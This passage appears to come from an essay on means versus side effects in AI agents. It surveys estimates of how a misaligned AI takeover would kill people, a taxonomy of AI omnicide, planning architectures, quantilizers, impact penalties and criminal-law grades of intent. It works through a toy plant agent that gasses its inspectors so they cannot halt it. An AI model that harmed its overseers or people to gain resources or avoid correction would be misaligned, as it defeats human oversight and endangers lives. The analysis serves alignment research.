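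The model also covers only one of the three situations at the lake. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, so waste can't drift from one region into the next. The inhabitants don't act, so the agent can't have a reason to remove them as rivals. Any harm to them comes from the agent's use of the place where they live.

### Energy, the sun and another AI

Nate Soares returned to the question in an online post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), which asks why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would destroy all life from earth. He gives three main reasons:

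- The biosphere contains a lot of energy. Burning it would let the AI do whatever it was going to do faster, and launch probes sooner. Because the universe is expanding, some galaxies that a probe could reach today will be out of reach later.
- The sun contains far more. If the AI encloses the sun to collect its light, or takes it apart, the earth freezes.
- People who have just built one superintelligence could build another. Taking them apart may be easier than guarding against whatever they build next.

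The reasons roughly match the three situations. Burning the biosphere uses people's surroundings and perhaps their bodies. The loss of sunlight is a side effect, because the AI wants the energy and gains nothing from the cold. The danger of a second AI gives the first a reason to want people gone.

Soares calls the answer overdetermined, meaning that each reason would be enough on its own. The plant agent's choice to vent was also overdetermined when the wind was fixed southward, since either the extra output or the inspectors' absence would have been reason enough. Under the removal test, the agent needed none of the harm, but under the guarantee test it intended both benefits. By the guarantee test, an AI with all of Soares's reasons would also intend to remove people, even if it would have killed them for the energy alone.

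He also answers the objection that people haven't killed all the cows. People keep cows because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. When cars arrived, people had a more useful alternative to horses, and the number of horses fell sharply. Horses survive today largely because some people like them.

### What it would cost to spare people

The AI researcher Paul Christiano commented on Soares's post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. Most of what the AI would lose by sparing them comes from delay. If it expands its industry as fast as it can, it will wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guessed that keeping the earth livable would slow it down by about a month rather than a year.

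An AI that enclosed the sun but let the earth keep its usual sunlight would give up only about half a billionth of the sun's output. By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figures, the energy in living matter equals only ten days of sunlight on the same land, and the AI could burn it only once.

An agent with exactly zero concern for people would still take the resources, because it would prefer even a trillionth more if nothing else changed. Christiano argued that almost any concern for people would be enough to outweigh so small a gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would care about its makers less than that. But small preferences could equally go the other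 way, so an AI might want people dead for some minor reason.

Christiano thought that if people die, conflict is the more likely cause. Finishing a few days earlier hardly matters to a whole society of AIs, but it could decide who gets most of the universe when one AI is fighting another, so an AI in a fight might take everything within reach, including what people need to live. A fairly weak AI might also kill people to get control or to carry out a threat. He thought these causes were more likely than an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them incidentally for resources. He said the same of unusual preferences, such as wanting to turn the earth in particular into a data centre. He put the chance that an AI takeover causes billions of deaths at about one half.

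When an AI at war with other AIs takes the resources people live on to arm itself, their starvation is still a side effect, as it was when the AI was only building. But those resources are now worth far more to it than a billionth of the total, so a slight concern for people no longer outweighs their value. By contrast, an AI that kills people to break their resistance intends to remove them as an obstacle.

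Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He expects one AI to win so quickly that long fights over resources are unlikely. He also thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people, but he doubts that this would save anyone. An AI that cared slightly about people might replace them with a version it liked better, just as people who preserved a wilderness might still change it to end the suffering of wild animals. The agent that filled the human region with 1s likewise cared about the region and changed it to suit its preferences.

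### Greenblatt's estimates

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates probabilities for these causes. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, assumes that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power, and asks how many people would die. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and his figures are guesses.

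| Cause | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | A large share of people, with a probability of about 25% | 15% |
| Killing that helps an AI take or keep power | About 25% of people on average, if industry hasn't caused extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
| An active wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition | Many people, with a probability of about 8% | 4% |
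| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

Greenblatt's estimate for industry starts from an assumption similar to Christiano's, that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs will have at least a small motivation to keep people alive despite this. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motivation won't be enough, because the AIs are impatient, because they are racing each other, or because they never get around to something that matters so little to them. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that the AIs have the motivation and act on it. He then adjusts this figure for other possibilities, such as AIs that care about people a good deal.

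Other civilisations might reward an AI for sparing people, and Greenblatt gives this motive more weight than kindness. People's survival would then be a means to a reward, and would last only as long as those civilisations wanted living people. One reader pointed out that more civilisations might reward an AI for storing a copy of humanity than for keeping a living population.

In the comments, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity, or does something comparably bad to them, from about 25 per cent to 35 per cent. He also raised his estimate of the chance of something like extinction from 15 per cent to 25 per cent.

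His division only roughly matches the one between means and side effects. Under industrial expansion he includes boiling the oceans, which is a by-product; taking the biosphere apart for energy and material, which is a use; and killing people who are mildly in the way, which removes an obstacle. So his 15 per cent isn't an estimate of how likely extinction is as a side effect.

An AI would give up little by avoiding the deaths in this category. Greenblatt thinks a very small motivation to spare people could prevent deaths from industry but probably not killings that help a takeover succeed. A small reason would also be enough to stop an AI from killing intentionally if it gained almost nothing by it. Whether slight concern will protect people therefore depends more on how much the AI gains from the act that would kill them than on whether it intends the deaths.

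### Does slight caring buy a slight share?

A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that a billionth of the universe is still an enormous amount. Suppose sparing the earth means losing one galaxy out of a billion. An AI that cared slightly about people might compare them with one more galaxy and choose the galaxy every time, just as someone who values peaches at 5 dollars and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches instead of spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples.

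Two simple utility functions show what the disagreement is about. Let *N* be the number of galaxies the AI could have, *c* the number it loses by sparing people, and *h* the value it puts on their survival. If its utility is the number of galaxies plus *h*, it spares people when

*h* > *c*

If its utility is instead the logarithm of the number of galaxies plus *h*, it spares them when

*h* > ln(*N* / (*N* − *c*)) ≈ *c* / *N*

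With *N* at a billion and *c* at 1, the first AI has to value everyone on earth more than a galaxy, while the second needs an *h* of only about a billionth. If the universe were a thousand times larger and the delay still lost the same share, *c* would be 1,000. The first AI would then have to care a thousand times as much, but the second would need the same *h* as before. Both agents choose the outcome they rank highest, and both care "slightly" in some sense of the word.

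The logarithm makes each extra galaxy worth less than the last. The reader thought the argument needed an assumption of this sort, but Greenblatt denied relying on it. He defined caring slightly as being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however rich one turns out to be, and called the case of the peaches a slight *preference* instead. He also noted that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on earth, or a population of aliens, to gain one more galaxy.

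He conceded that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't spare people, since it has no reason to favour the arrangement that was there first. His hope depends on the AI having something more like respect for the wishes of those who already exist. An agent that ranks outcomes can have this concern if the outcomes include what happens to people along the way, but its utility function has to give the concern enough weight.

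Another commenter calculated how much computation an AI would give up by keeping one person alive. If a kilogram of matter could do 10³⁵ calculations a second, and the person needed 100 times their weight in matter, the AI would give up about 10³⁹ calculations every second. The commenter estimated that all of today's computers would need 3 billion years to do that many. An AI that counted calculations in absolute terms would hardly think the person worth it. But the same matter is a negligible share of a galaxy, so the estimate doesn't settle whether an AI would care about the absolute amount or the share.

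The commenter with the peaches also asked why small motives should favour *preserving* people. An AI might slightly prefer a more beautiful, law-abiding or productive earth, and any of these preferences could be fatal to people. Greenblatt replied that keeping people alive would take few resources, even for an AI that did something else with the planet. That is true, but the AI would still need a reason to use resources that way.

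### Sorting the end of humanity by intent

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) use intent to classify events in which AI kills all or nearly all people. If there was no intent to kill, they call the event unintentional omnicide. Otherwise, they sort it by who had the intent: states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. When a scenario fits several categories, they use the earliest one, starting with unintentional omnicide.

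In the unintentional scenario, machines come to run the economy and much of politics. Solar panels are more profitable than crops, so they replace the crops on farmland, and pollution that is harmless to machines builds up. Most people starve. Nobody intends this, although many accept it as a side effect of progress.

In their scenario of intentional omnicide by AI, a war kills much of humanity, and the AIs in charge then build an economy that no longer needs people. After that, they harvest the biosphere, including the people left in it, for building material and fuel.

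Farmland is a means to solar power just as bodies are a means to building material. By the guarantee test, the AIs want the land in one story and the carbon in the other, and they would gain nothing from the deaths themselves in either. Critch and Tsimerman nevertheless put the two endings on opposite sides of their main division. This fits the ordinary judgment that taking a person apart is too close to killing her to count as anything else, while taking her field is further removed from her death. The harvest may also get its label from the war that precedes it, which involves plenty of intentional killing.

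Even the unintentional story includes intentional killings. When the food runs out, some people rebel, and the machines kill them "as pests". Critch and Tsimerman count the whole event as intentional if an intent to kill a few people results in the deaths of nearly everyone. The rebels' deaths don't cause the famine, so this rule doesn't necessarily apply. But an AI that takes people's food will probably have to decide what to do when they try to get it back. Their resistance to a harm that began as a side effect gives the AI a reason to remove them.

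### Taking the ocean, leaving people without it

Suppose an AI takes the ocean to cool its machines. Taking the ocean is a means to that end, and leaving people without an ocean is a side effect, because their loss doesn't help cool the machines. Both descriptions apply to the same act. If a modeller used a single variable for who has the ocean, with the values "the AI" and "people", the guarantee test would imply that the AI intends people not to have it. With separate variables for the AI's supply and people's supply, the test would imply that the AI intends only to have the water.

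The choice of description isn't arbitrary if one of the two things can happen without the other. Greenblatt suggests that an AI with a very small concern for people might boil the oceans and keep everyone alive in shelters. An AI that only wanted the ocean would lose only the resources used for the shelters. An AI that wanted to be rid of its rivals would lose more, because the people in the shelters could still build another AI. An AI that wanted the material in people's bodies would lose that material.

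For an AI with no such concern, a shelter is another source of water, metal and energy. If these are worth more than the effort of taking them, the AI will take them, and then whatever the survivors find next. To the people inside, this would look like Bennett's terror bomber dropping another bomb on a survivor. The AI would still not be seeking their deaths, but the difference would show only when they had nothing left worth taking. An AI that wanted resources would stop then, while one that feared the survivors as rivals would have to go on.

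## Limited planning compared with ranking every outcome

An observer may have to watch an AI for a long time before its behaviour shows which harms it seeks. With some planning programs, the observer could read this from the plan instead, because these programs add a step only because a later step needs it, and they record which step needs what.

### Planning backward from a goal

A *backward planner* starts with a goal, which is a list of conditions that must be true at the end, and a library of actions that lists what each action requires and what it changes. The planner takes a condition that isn't true yet, finds an action that makes it true, and adds that action to the plan. It then adds the action's requirements to the list of conditions. It stops when every condition on the list either already holds or results from a step in the plan.

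Suppose the plant's goal is to run without the filter and without a halt. Running without the filter requires an outlet for the gas, and either duct would work. An empty inspectors' post would prevent a halt, and the post would empty if gas reached the inspectors and made them ill. The southern duct would carry gas to them, so opening it meets both needs.

| Condition | What brings it about | What needs it |
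|---|---|---|
| The gas has an outlet | Opening the southern duct | Running without the filter |
| Gas reaches the post | Opening the southern duct | The inspectors falling ill |
| The inspectors are ill | Gas at the post | The post emptying |
| The post is empty | The inspectors leaving | Preventing a halt |

Every condition in the first column is a means. The gas also leaves a smell and scars the lungs of some inspectors, but no step in the plan depends on either effect, so both are side effects. The planner doesn't solve the problem of closeness, because the scarring becomes a means if the library describes nausea and scarring together as "ill".

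A planner also has to check whether anything will undo a condition before the step that needs it. If the ministry is about to send the inspectors gas masks, the planner must stop the delivery or find another way to empty the post, but it can ignore a delivery of masks to the villagers.

The distinction between means and side effects is sharp here because whoever wrote the goal had already settled it. Suppose the wind always blows south. If the goal is only to run without the filter, the planner opens the duct and the inspectors' illness is a side effect, even though it prevents halts. If the goal also rules out a halt, the planner opens the same duct, but the illness is now a means. The original agent has neither goal. It benefits from the inspectors' absence but doesn't need it, and a list of required conditions can't represent a benefit that isn't required.

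The record also depends on how the program searches. A program that works forward from the present, tries every sequence of actions and scores the results could choose the same plan without recording what any step is for. Someone could work out each step's purpose afterwards from the library, just as the formal tests identify it from a causal model.

### What intentions do for people

People plan more like the backward planner than like a program that scores every outcome. Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that intentions can't be reduced to desires and beliefs, because they are parts of plans that coordinate what a person does over time. In his theory, intentions have three roles.

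Once an agent intends to do something, it has to work out how to do it. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives the example of someone who has decided to read a certain book today. She has to work out how to get it, perhaps from the library or a bookshop, but she doesn't have to reconsider everything else she could do with the day.

An intention also rules out conflicting options. A person who knows he can't both play basketball and finish a paper today can rationally want to do both, but he can't rationally intend to do both.

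Finally, an intention guides persistent effort. Bratman's video-game player watches the target, adjusts his aim, and stops when he sees that he has hit it.

A foreseen side effect has none of these roles. Bratman imagines running a marathon and believing that it will wear down his sneakers. He isn't disposed to work out how to wear them down, but he would work out how to get to the track if he had to be there by 9 a.m.

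Bratman and colleagues tie these roles to limited time and computing power. They grant that an agent without such limits could perhaps work out at every instant which available action has the highest expected utility. A real agent needs time to do this, and the longer it deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that make its reasoning out of date. Plans reduce deliberation by narrowing what the agent has to consider, but only if they are fairly stable, because an agent that kept reconsidering them would save nothing. Plans should also be partial, since detailed plans for the distant future often turn out to be useless.

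### Three designs for limited agents

Bratman and colleagues turned this account into an architecture with separate stores for beliefs, desires, and intentions. One component looks for ways to carry out the agent's existing plans, and another proposes new options when circumstances change. A filter then removes options that conflict with those plans, and the agent weighs only the remaining options.

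The filter has to take much less computing than the weighing it replaces. For example, it might reject any option that overlaps in time with something the agent already plans to do. Because a crude filter will sometimes block a good option, the design includes an override for problems and opportunities important enough to reopen a plan. If the override is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders constantly, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses important changes.

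A plant agent of this kind might adopt the intention to keep the inspectors' post empty. It would look for ways to do that, and it would reject an offer to let the inspectors work indoors without calculating the offer's value. It could store the villagers' illness as a belief, and then it would not look for ways to cause the illness or reject options that would prevent it. But this works only if the agent adds just the useful part of its chosen option to its intentions, and the package deal argument is an objection to this step.

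*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) uses a formal logic to define intention as a goal to which the agent is committed. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes agents with such commitments. A "fanatically" committed agent keeps its goal until it believes it has achieved it or can't. An agent with a weaker commitment may also drop the goal when some other condition holds. This commitment separates an intention from a foreseen effect. Somebody who goes to the dentist expects pain, but if she came to believe the treatment was painless, she would still go and wouldn't try to get hurt.

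Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if the person at some point stops believing that the pain will follow. If she always believes it, her changing goals and beliefs don't distinguish the pain from the treatment. Likewise, an agent at the plant that never doubted that northern gas makes villagers ill would be committed to their illness.

Their own logic removes this dependence on changes of belief. It represents an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions by three sets of possible worlds, each of which is a tree of possible futures. (The architecture is called BDI, for belief, desire and intention.) The agent believes whatever is true in all its belief worlds and has as a goal whatever is true in all its goal worlds. Each belief world must contain a goal world, made by cutting away some of its branches, but other goal worlds may match nothing the agent believes possible. If the dentist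 fills the tooth painlessly in one of these, pain is absent from that goal world and so isn't a goal, however firmly the patient believes it is unavoidable. Intentions are related to goals in the same way.

This result shows that an agent needn't intend what it believes will accompany its goal. The textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* likewise lists, among the properties of rational intentions, that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect. But the result doesn't identify which accompaniments are side effects. Suppose the plant agent intends to avoid a halt and believes this will happen only if the post is empty. The logic allows it to intend to avoid the halt without intending that the post be empty, just as it allows the patient not to intend the pain, because a necessary means and an unavoidable side effect both have the form "whenever this, also that".

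Committing to an intention saves computation, but it can make an agent continue a harm that is no longer useful. Rao and Georgeff also distinguish three strategies for keeping an intention. A *blindly* committed agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only while it is still a goal. Suppose the ministry installs a remote switch, so that emptying the post no longer prevents halts. A blindly committed agent would go on gassing the inspectors, and so would a single-minded agent if it believed it could still succeed. Only the open-minded agent would stop, once it had dropped the goal of emptying the post.

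Engineers have also used such designs in practice. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was on trial at Sydney airport. They present air-traffic management as an example of a task whose practical limits call for an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions.

### What an ideal agent can do without

An ideal outcome-ranking agent has unlimited computing power, so it needs no filter and doesn't have to settle anything in advance. Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, model such an agent with a decision tree that branches at the agent's choices and at chance events. They conclude that an ideal agent's intentions to act reduce to a plan already in the tree, which assigns an action to each choice the agent may reach. Intentions can still help it choose between equally good plans. The reduction fails when merely having an intention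 has effects, as when somebody offers a person a prize for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not he later drinks it.

Van Hees and Roy also let the agent intend outcomes, but only those that its plan guarantees. Someone can intend to buy a lottery ticket, for instance, but not to win. This rule gives strange results at the plant, where an agent that vents north can't intend an output of 103, because the inspectors may halt production, but can intend the villagers' illness, which is certain. The rule was meant to keep plans consistent, and it can't separate aims from side effects.

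No physical machine can score every plan. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that a realistic agent can't aim to find optimal plans or compare plans by their expected values alone. A real agent that approximates ranking every outcome may therefore use partial plans and subgoals, and someone with access to them could identify some of its means. But the agent would use them because its computing power is limited, so there could be fewer of them to inspect as computing power grows.

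### Acting again when the harm wears off

An ideal agent keeps no list of intentions, but it may still act as if it did. Suppose the agent has vented south and the inspectors recover halfway through the week. The expected loss from a halt in the second half is 1 unit, and a second dose of gas would reduce output by 0.3 units, so the agent doses them again for an expected gain of 0.7 units. If it has vented north and the villagers recover, a second dose would reduce output by 0.3 units with no benefit, so the agent leaves them alone.

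This is the difference Bennett saw between the two bombers when a civilian survives, and it matches Bratman's description of the video-game player. The agent watches the post, adjusts the dose to what it sees, and stops when the post is empty. It doesn't need a plan structure to do this, because it can recalculate at each moment.

The agent's behaviour also fits the other roles of intention. It won't invite the inspectors back after gassing them, since that would lower its expected utility. It will also finish what it has started without any commitment to do so. Suppose it can empty the post with gas or with a false fire alarm. Each method takes two steps, and each step lowers utility by 0.1, so the two are equally good at the start. After one step towards the gas, finishing would lower utility by another 0.1, while switching to the alarm would lower it by 0.2, so the agent continues with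 the gas.

But persistence needs careful handling as a test of intention. Consider four cases:

| Case | Does the harm recur? | Does the agent gain from the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant vents north every week, and the villagers fall ill every week | Yes | No |
| The inspectors were due to visit only on Monday, and recover on Tuesday | No | Yes, on Monday |
| With the wind fixed southward, the agent would have vented anyway, but gives the inspectors a second dose | Yes | Yes |
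| An automatic valve releases gas whenever the lights in the post come on | Yes | The valve has no goals |

In the first case, the villagers relapse as regularly as they would if the agent were trying to keep them ill. The difference is that the agent would vent just as much gas if they had never recovered. To see this, an observer would have to change the villagers' health and check whether the agent then vented a different amount.

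The example of the Monday inspectors shows that a means can stop mattering once it has served its purpose, so the observer has to ask what the agent would do if the harm wore off before then. Even that isn't enough if a second dose would reduce the agent's utility too much. If the reduction were 1.2 units, the agent would let the inspectors recover halfway through the week, although it had gassed them to keep them away.

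When the wind is fixed, persistence gives the same result as the guarantee test and a different result from the removal test. The agent will give up resources to prolong the inspectors' illness, even though it didn't need the illness.

The valve persists even though it has no goals. If the designers credited the plant for output lost in halts, the agent would stop giving up output for second doses, but the valve would continue as before. Persistence is therefore evidence that an agent seeks a harm only if the persistence would end once the harm no longer brought a benefit.

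With that condition, persistence is enough to show that the agent seeks the inspectors' illness and merely tolerates the villagers', but not that it intends the inspectors' illness in Bratman's sense. A person who intends something has settled the question and resists reopening it, whereas this agent reconsiders everything at every moment and happens to reach the same answer. One could fairly reply that settling a question matters only to agents that lack the time or capacity to keep recalculating.

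### Fixing the whole policy at the start

The persistence argument assumed that the agent reconsiders when the inspectors recover, but the agent could instead decide everything at the beginning. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, gives a reason for choosing among conditional policies instead of ordinary actions. Suppose somebody would enjoy a film more than a book, but there is a 50 per cent chance that a bus strike will stop him from getting to the cinema. The expected value of going to the film leaves out that chance, because it covers only what happens if he goes. He has to rank policies that allow for failure, such as going if he can and reading if he can't.

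At the plant, a policy would include an instruction for what to do if the inspectors recover. Let *p* be the probability that they do so halfway through the week. The agent compares:

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Vent south, and do nothing if the inspectors recover | 103 − *p* |
| Vent south, and use a second dose if they recover | 103 − 0.3*p* |

The policy with the second dose is better by 0.7*p*. Adding a second dose for recovering villagers to a northern policy makes it worse by 0.3*p*, where *p* is now the villagers' chance of recovery. So the agent that decides once will behave just like the agent that recalculates, provided that it gave recovery some chance, however small. When the inspectors recover, it needs no current reason to gas them again, because it is carrying out an instruction that was worth including in its policy on Monday.

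The two agents can behave differently if recovery had zero probability when the policy was chosen. At *p* = 0 the two policies tie, so the agent might have picked the one that does nothing if the inspectors recover, or one that does something irrelevant, such as sending them flowers. Its failure to act again would then show only that it hadn't expected them to recover. To learn what purpose the illness served, an observer would have to look at Monday's calculation.

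When an agent chooses one policy for everything, the second dose, the unfiltered gas and the villagers' coughs become parts of a single choice. We can still distinguish useful harms from useless ones by changing one instruction, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether total expected utility falls. The evidence is then what the policy would have been worth without that instruction, rather than what the agent does later.

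### Choosing at random from the better plans

Designers can make an agent less dangerous without finding out which harms it seeks. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which starts from a *base distribution* that gives each plan a probability and might reflect what people ordinarily do. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected utility and keeps plans from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction *q*. Then it picks one of these plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

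The quantilizer divides the base probability of every plan it keeps by *q* and gives all other plans a probability of zero. No plan can therefore become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If each plan *a* does some amount of harm *c*(*a*), which is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(*a*) × *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ B(*a*) × *c*(*a*)

where Q is the quantilizer's probability for a plan and B is the base probability. The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

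Suppose the plant's past managers filtered the gas in 98.99 per cent of weeks, vented north in 1 per cent and vented south in 0.01 per cent.

| Fraction *q* | Filter | Vent north | Vent south | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the managers' habits) | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.0 |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 98.3 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 101.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 103.0 |

At *q* = 0.01, the inspectors fall ill in one week out of a hundred, rather than every week as under an outcome-ranking agent. But the villagers fall ill in 99 weeks out of a hundred. Their illness is a side effect, and it becomes 99 times as likely because it accompanies the saving on the filter. The quantilizer raises the probability of whatever accompanies a high score, whether or not it contributes to that score.

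The bound also covers only one choice. If the agent makes a new choice every week with *q* = 0.01, the chance that it gasses the inspectors at least once in a year is about 41 per cent.

Quantilizing works well against harms that have only a tie-breaking advantage, such as the village schedules, which an outcome-ranking agent picks practically every time for a gain of 0.02 units. If the 10,000 moor schedules and 10,000 village schedules all have equal base probabilities, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses from the best 200, of which about 105 are harmful. The chance of harm falls to about 53 per cent, and the agent gives up only about 0.1 units of output. The bound on the chance of harm is uninformative here, because dividing the base probability of harm, 0.5, by 0.01 gives 50, and a probability can never exceed 1.

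### Charging for side effects

Another approach keeps the ranking and subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

score = expected utility − λ × impact

Here λ sets the size of the penalty for the agent's impact. Impact is hard to measure without listing everything that people care about. Victoria Krakovna and co-authors proposed measuring how much harder the agent's action makes it to reach various states of the world, compared with doing nothing. This measure gives a small penalty for temporary nausea and a large one for permanently scarred lungs.

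The same penalty for harming villagers and inspectors has different effects. Suppose scarring either group lowers utility by 4 units. With the southern duct closed, the utility of venting north falls from 101 to 97, so the agent filters for 98 and the villagers stay well. With the duct open, the utility of venting south falls from 103 to 99, which still beats filtering, so the agent gasses the inspectors. The penalty prevents the harm that is a side effect but not the harm that is a means, which is the reverse of what a believer in double effect would want. The agent gains more from a harm that is useful to it, so preventing that harm takes a larger penalty.

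Alex Turner and co-authors measured impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Penalizing impact measured this way happens to treat the inspectors differently from the villagers. In the version of the plant where the inspectors will close it for good unless the agent removes them, suppose the other goals are random rewards between 0 and 1 for each final state. Removing the inspectors changes the reward the agent could get by 1/3 on average, so the agent is penalized. It isn't penalized for making the villagers ill, because that doesn't change the reward it could get.

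With a large enough λ, this agent would leave its overseers alone but keep gassing the village. It would incur the same penalty for disabling the inspectors by accident as for doing so deliberately, because the penalty depends on how much its abilities change, not why. Path-specific objectives instead remove the agent's reward for the harm, without penalizing the harm itself.

Designers also have to choose a baseline for measuring the agent's impact. If they use the world as it was at the start, instead of as it would have been had the agent done nothing, an inspector's retirement counts as impact even if the agent didn't cause it. The agent then gains by keeping her in her job, and any harm it does her for that purpose is a means of avoiding the impact penalty.

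## Criminal law's grades of fault applied to an optimizer

An impact penalty doesn't depend on why the agent caused a harm. Criminal courts usually have to consider this, because whether a killing is murder, manslaughter or no crime can depend on what the killer wanted, expected or failed to notice. Lawyers have therefore had to define the difference between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it in words that a jury can apply.

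### Four grades of fault

The best-known American definitions are in the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers, judges and scholars, completed in 1962. It isn't law in itself, but England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, counts twenty-five states whose rules on fault it influenced. Under its section 2.02, a person causes a result such as an injury

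- *purposely* if it is his "conscious object" to cause it,
- *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it,
- *recklessly* if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and
- *negligently* if he fails to notice such a risk and should have noticed it.

For recklessness and negligence, the defendant's conduct must also fall grossly short of what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do in his situation. Proof of a higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a prosecutor who has to prove recklessness can prove knowledge or purpose instead. If a criminal statute doesn't mention a grade, recklessness is the minimum.

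Knowledge and recklessness differ mainly in how probable the person thinks the harm is. The definition of purpose doesn't mention probability. A poor marksman who shoots at somebody far away, hoping to hit him, acts purposely even if he thinks he will very likely miss.

A computer program can't commit a crime under the Code, which defines an act as a bodily movement and a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation. We can still see how the grades would sort the plant agent's harms by supposing that a human manager makes every decision using the agent's calculation, and that "conscious" means the harm appears in that calculation.

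### Grading the harms at the plant

The agent vents south instead of north because the inspectors' illness is worth 2 units. That illness is a means, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) notes that a leading English textbook counts the steps a person needs to reach a goal as directly intended. The agent therefore acts purposely towards the inspectors. With the southern duct closed, it vents north knowing that the villagers will certainly fall ill, but it gains nothing from their illness, so it acts knowingly towards them.

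Now suppose the agent filters the gas but could run the plant at higher pressure. This would raise the value of filtering from 98 to 99, with a 5 per cent chance that a pipe bursts and makes people at a nearby campsite ill. A leak wouldn't affect output, so the agent raises the pressure. It acts recklessly if a 5 per cent risk is substantial and one unit of output doesn't justify it. The Code gives no figure for "substantial", and the agent's score can't be used to decide whether the risk is "unjustifiable", because it leaves out the campers' health. A court would have to weigh their health against the extra unit of output. If the plant were making a medicine in short supply, the same risk might be justified.

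Finally, suppose that the filtered gas reacts with winter fog to form an acid that harms people on a hill farm, and that the agent's model doesn't include fog. The agent is at most negligent, and only if a reasonable manager would have known about the reaction. If no chemist had discovered it yet, the agent wouldn't be at fault.

| Who falls ill | Probability in the agent's model | Benefit to the agent | Grade |
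|---|---|---|---|
| The inspectors | 1 | 2 units | Purpose |
| The villagers | 1 | 0 | Knowledge |
| The campers | 0.05 | 0 | Recklessness, if the risk is unjustifiable |
| The farmers | Not in the model | 0 | Negligence, if a reasonable manager would have noticed |

The problem of closeness is much less difficult when knowledge is its own grade of fault. An agent that is practically certain its act will scar the inspectors' lungs causes the scars knowingly, whether or not it aims at them, and knowledge is sufficient fault for many crimes.

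### Virtual certainty in English law

In England, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, so the courts have had to decide when foreseeing a death amounts to intending it. The House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) reviews how the answer changed. In a 1961 case, a driver trying to avoid arrest drove off with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman died. The Lords, then the highest court, ruled that it was murder if the driver foresaw death or serious injury as likely, and that the law would treat him as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have. Lawyers severely criticised the ruling, and in 1967 Parliament reversed it by requiring juries to consider what the accused himself foresaw. In the 1970s the Lords upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down her romantic rival's house and killed the rival's children, although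 the jury needed to find only that she knew death or serious injury was highly probable.

The present rule comes from *Nedrick* (1986), in which a man poured paraffin through the front door of a house and lit it, and a child died. The Court of Appeal said that in such cases jurors may not infer an intention to kill or seriously injure unless they are sure that death or serious injury was a virtual certainty, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realised this.

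Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing his skull. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to hurt the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if Woollin had realised a "substantial risk" of serious injury existed. The House of Lords held that this direction blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

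It isn't clear whether foreseeing a result as virtually certain is a kind of intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, said the effect of the earlier ruling was that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". But the direction in that ruling, which the House of Lords quoted in full, specifies when jurors may not find intention and leaves open whether they must find it once they are sure of the two facts. The Court of Appeal remarked in 2003 that the judge who wrote the direction had thought of it as a rule of evidence.

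If the gas were lethal and the agent vented it north, an English jury could find that the agent intended the villagers' deaths. The English rule allows this by broadening the meaning of "intention". The Model Penal Code can also treat the killings as murder, but it distinguishes killing purposely from killing knowingly and includes both in its definition of murder.

Neither approach leaves much room for the doctrine of double effect, and Lyons, writing in a criminal-law journal, says that legal theorists usually give the doctrine little attention or reject it outright. This makes surgeons a difficult case. Ashton points out that a surgeon who operates to save a life often does serious harm, either as a means or as a near-certain side effect, so the law has to excuse him on grounds other than a theory of intention.

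The English threshold for murder is high enough to exclude some very dangerous people. Lord Steyn considered a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team. The terrorist may well not have foreseen that death as a virtual certainty, so he might not be guilty of murder. Lord Steyn accepted this because manslaughter can carry a life sentence.

### Attempts that fail

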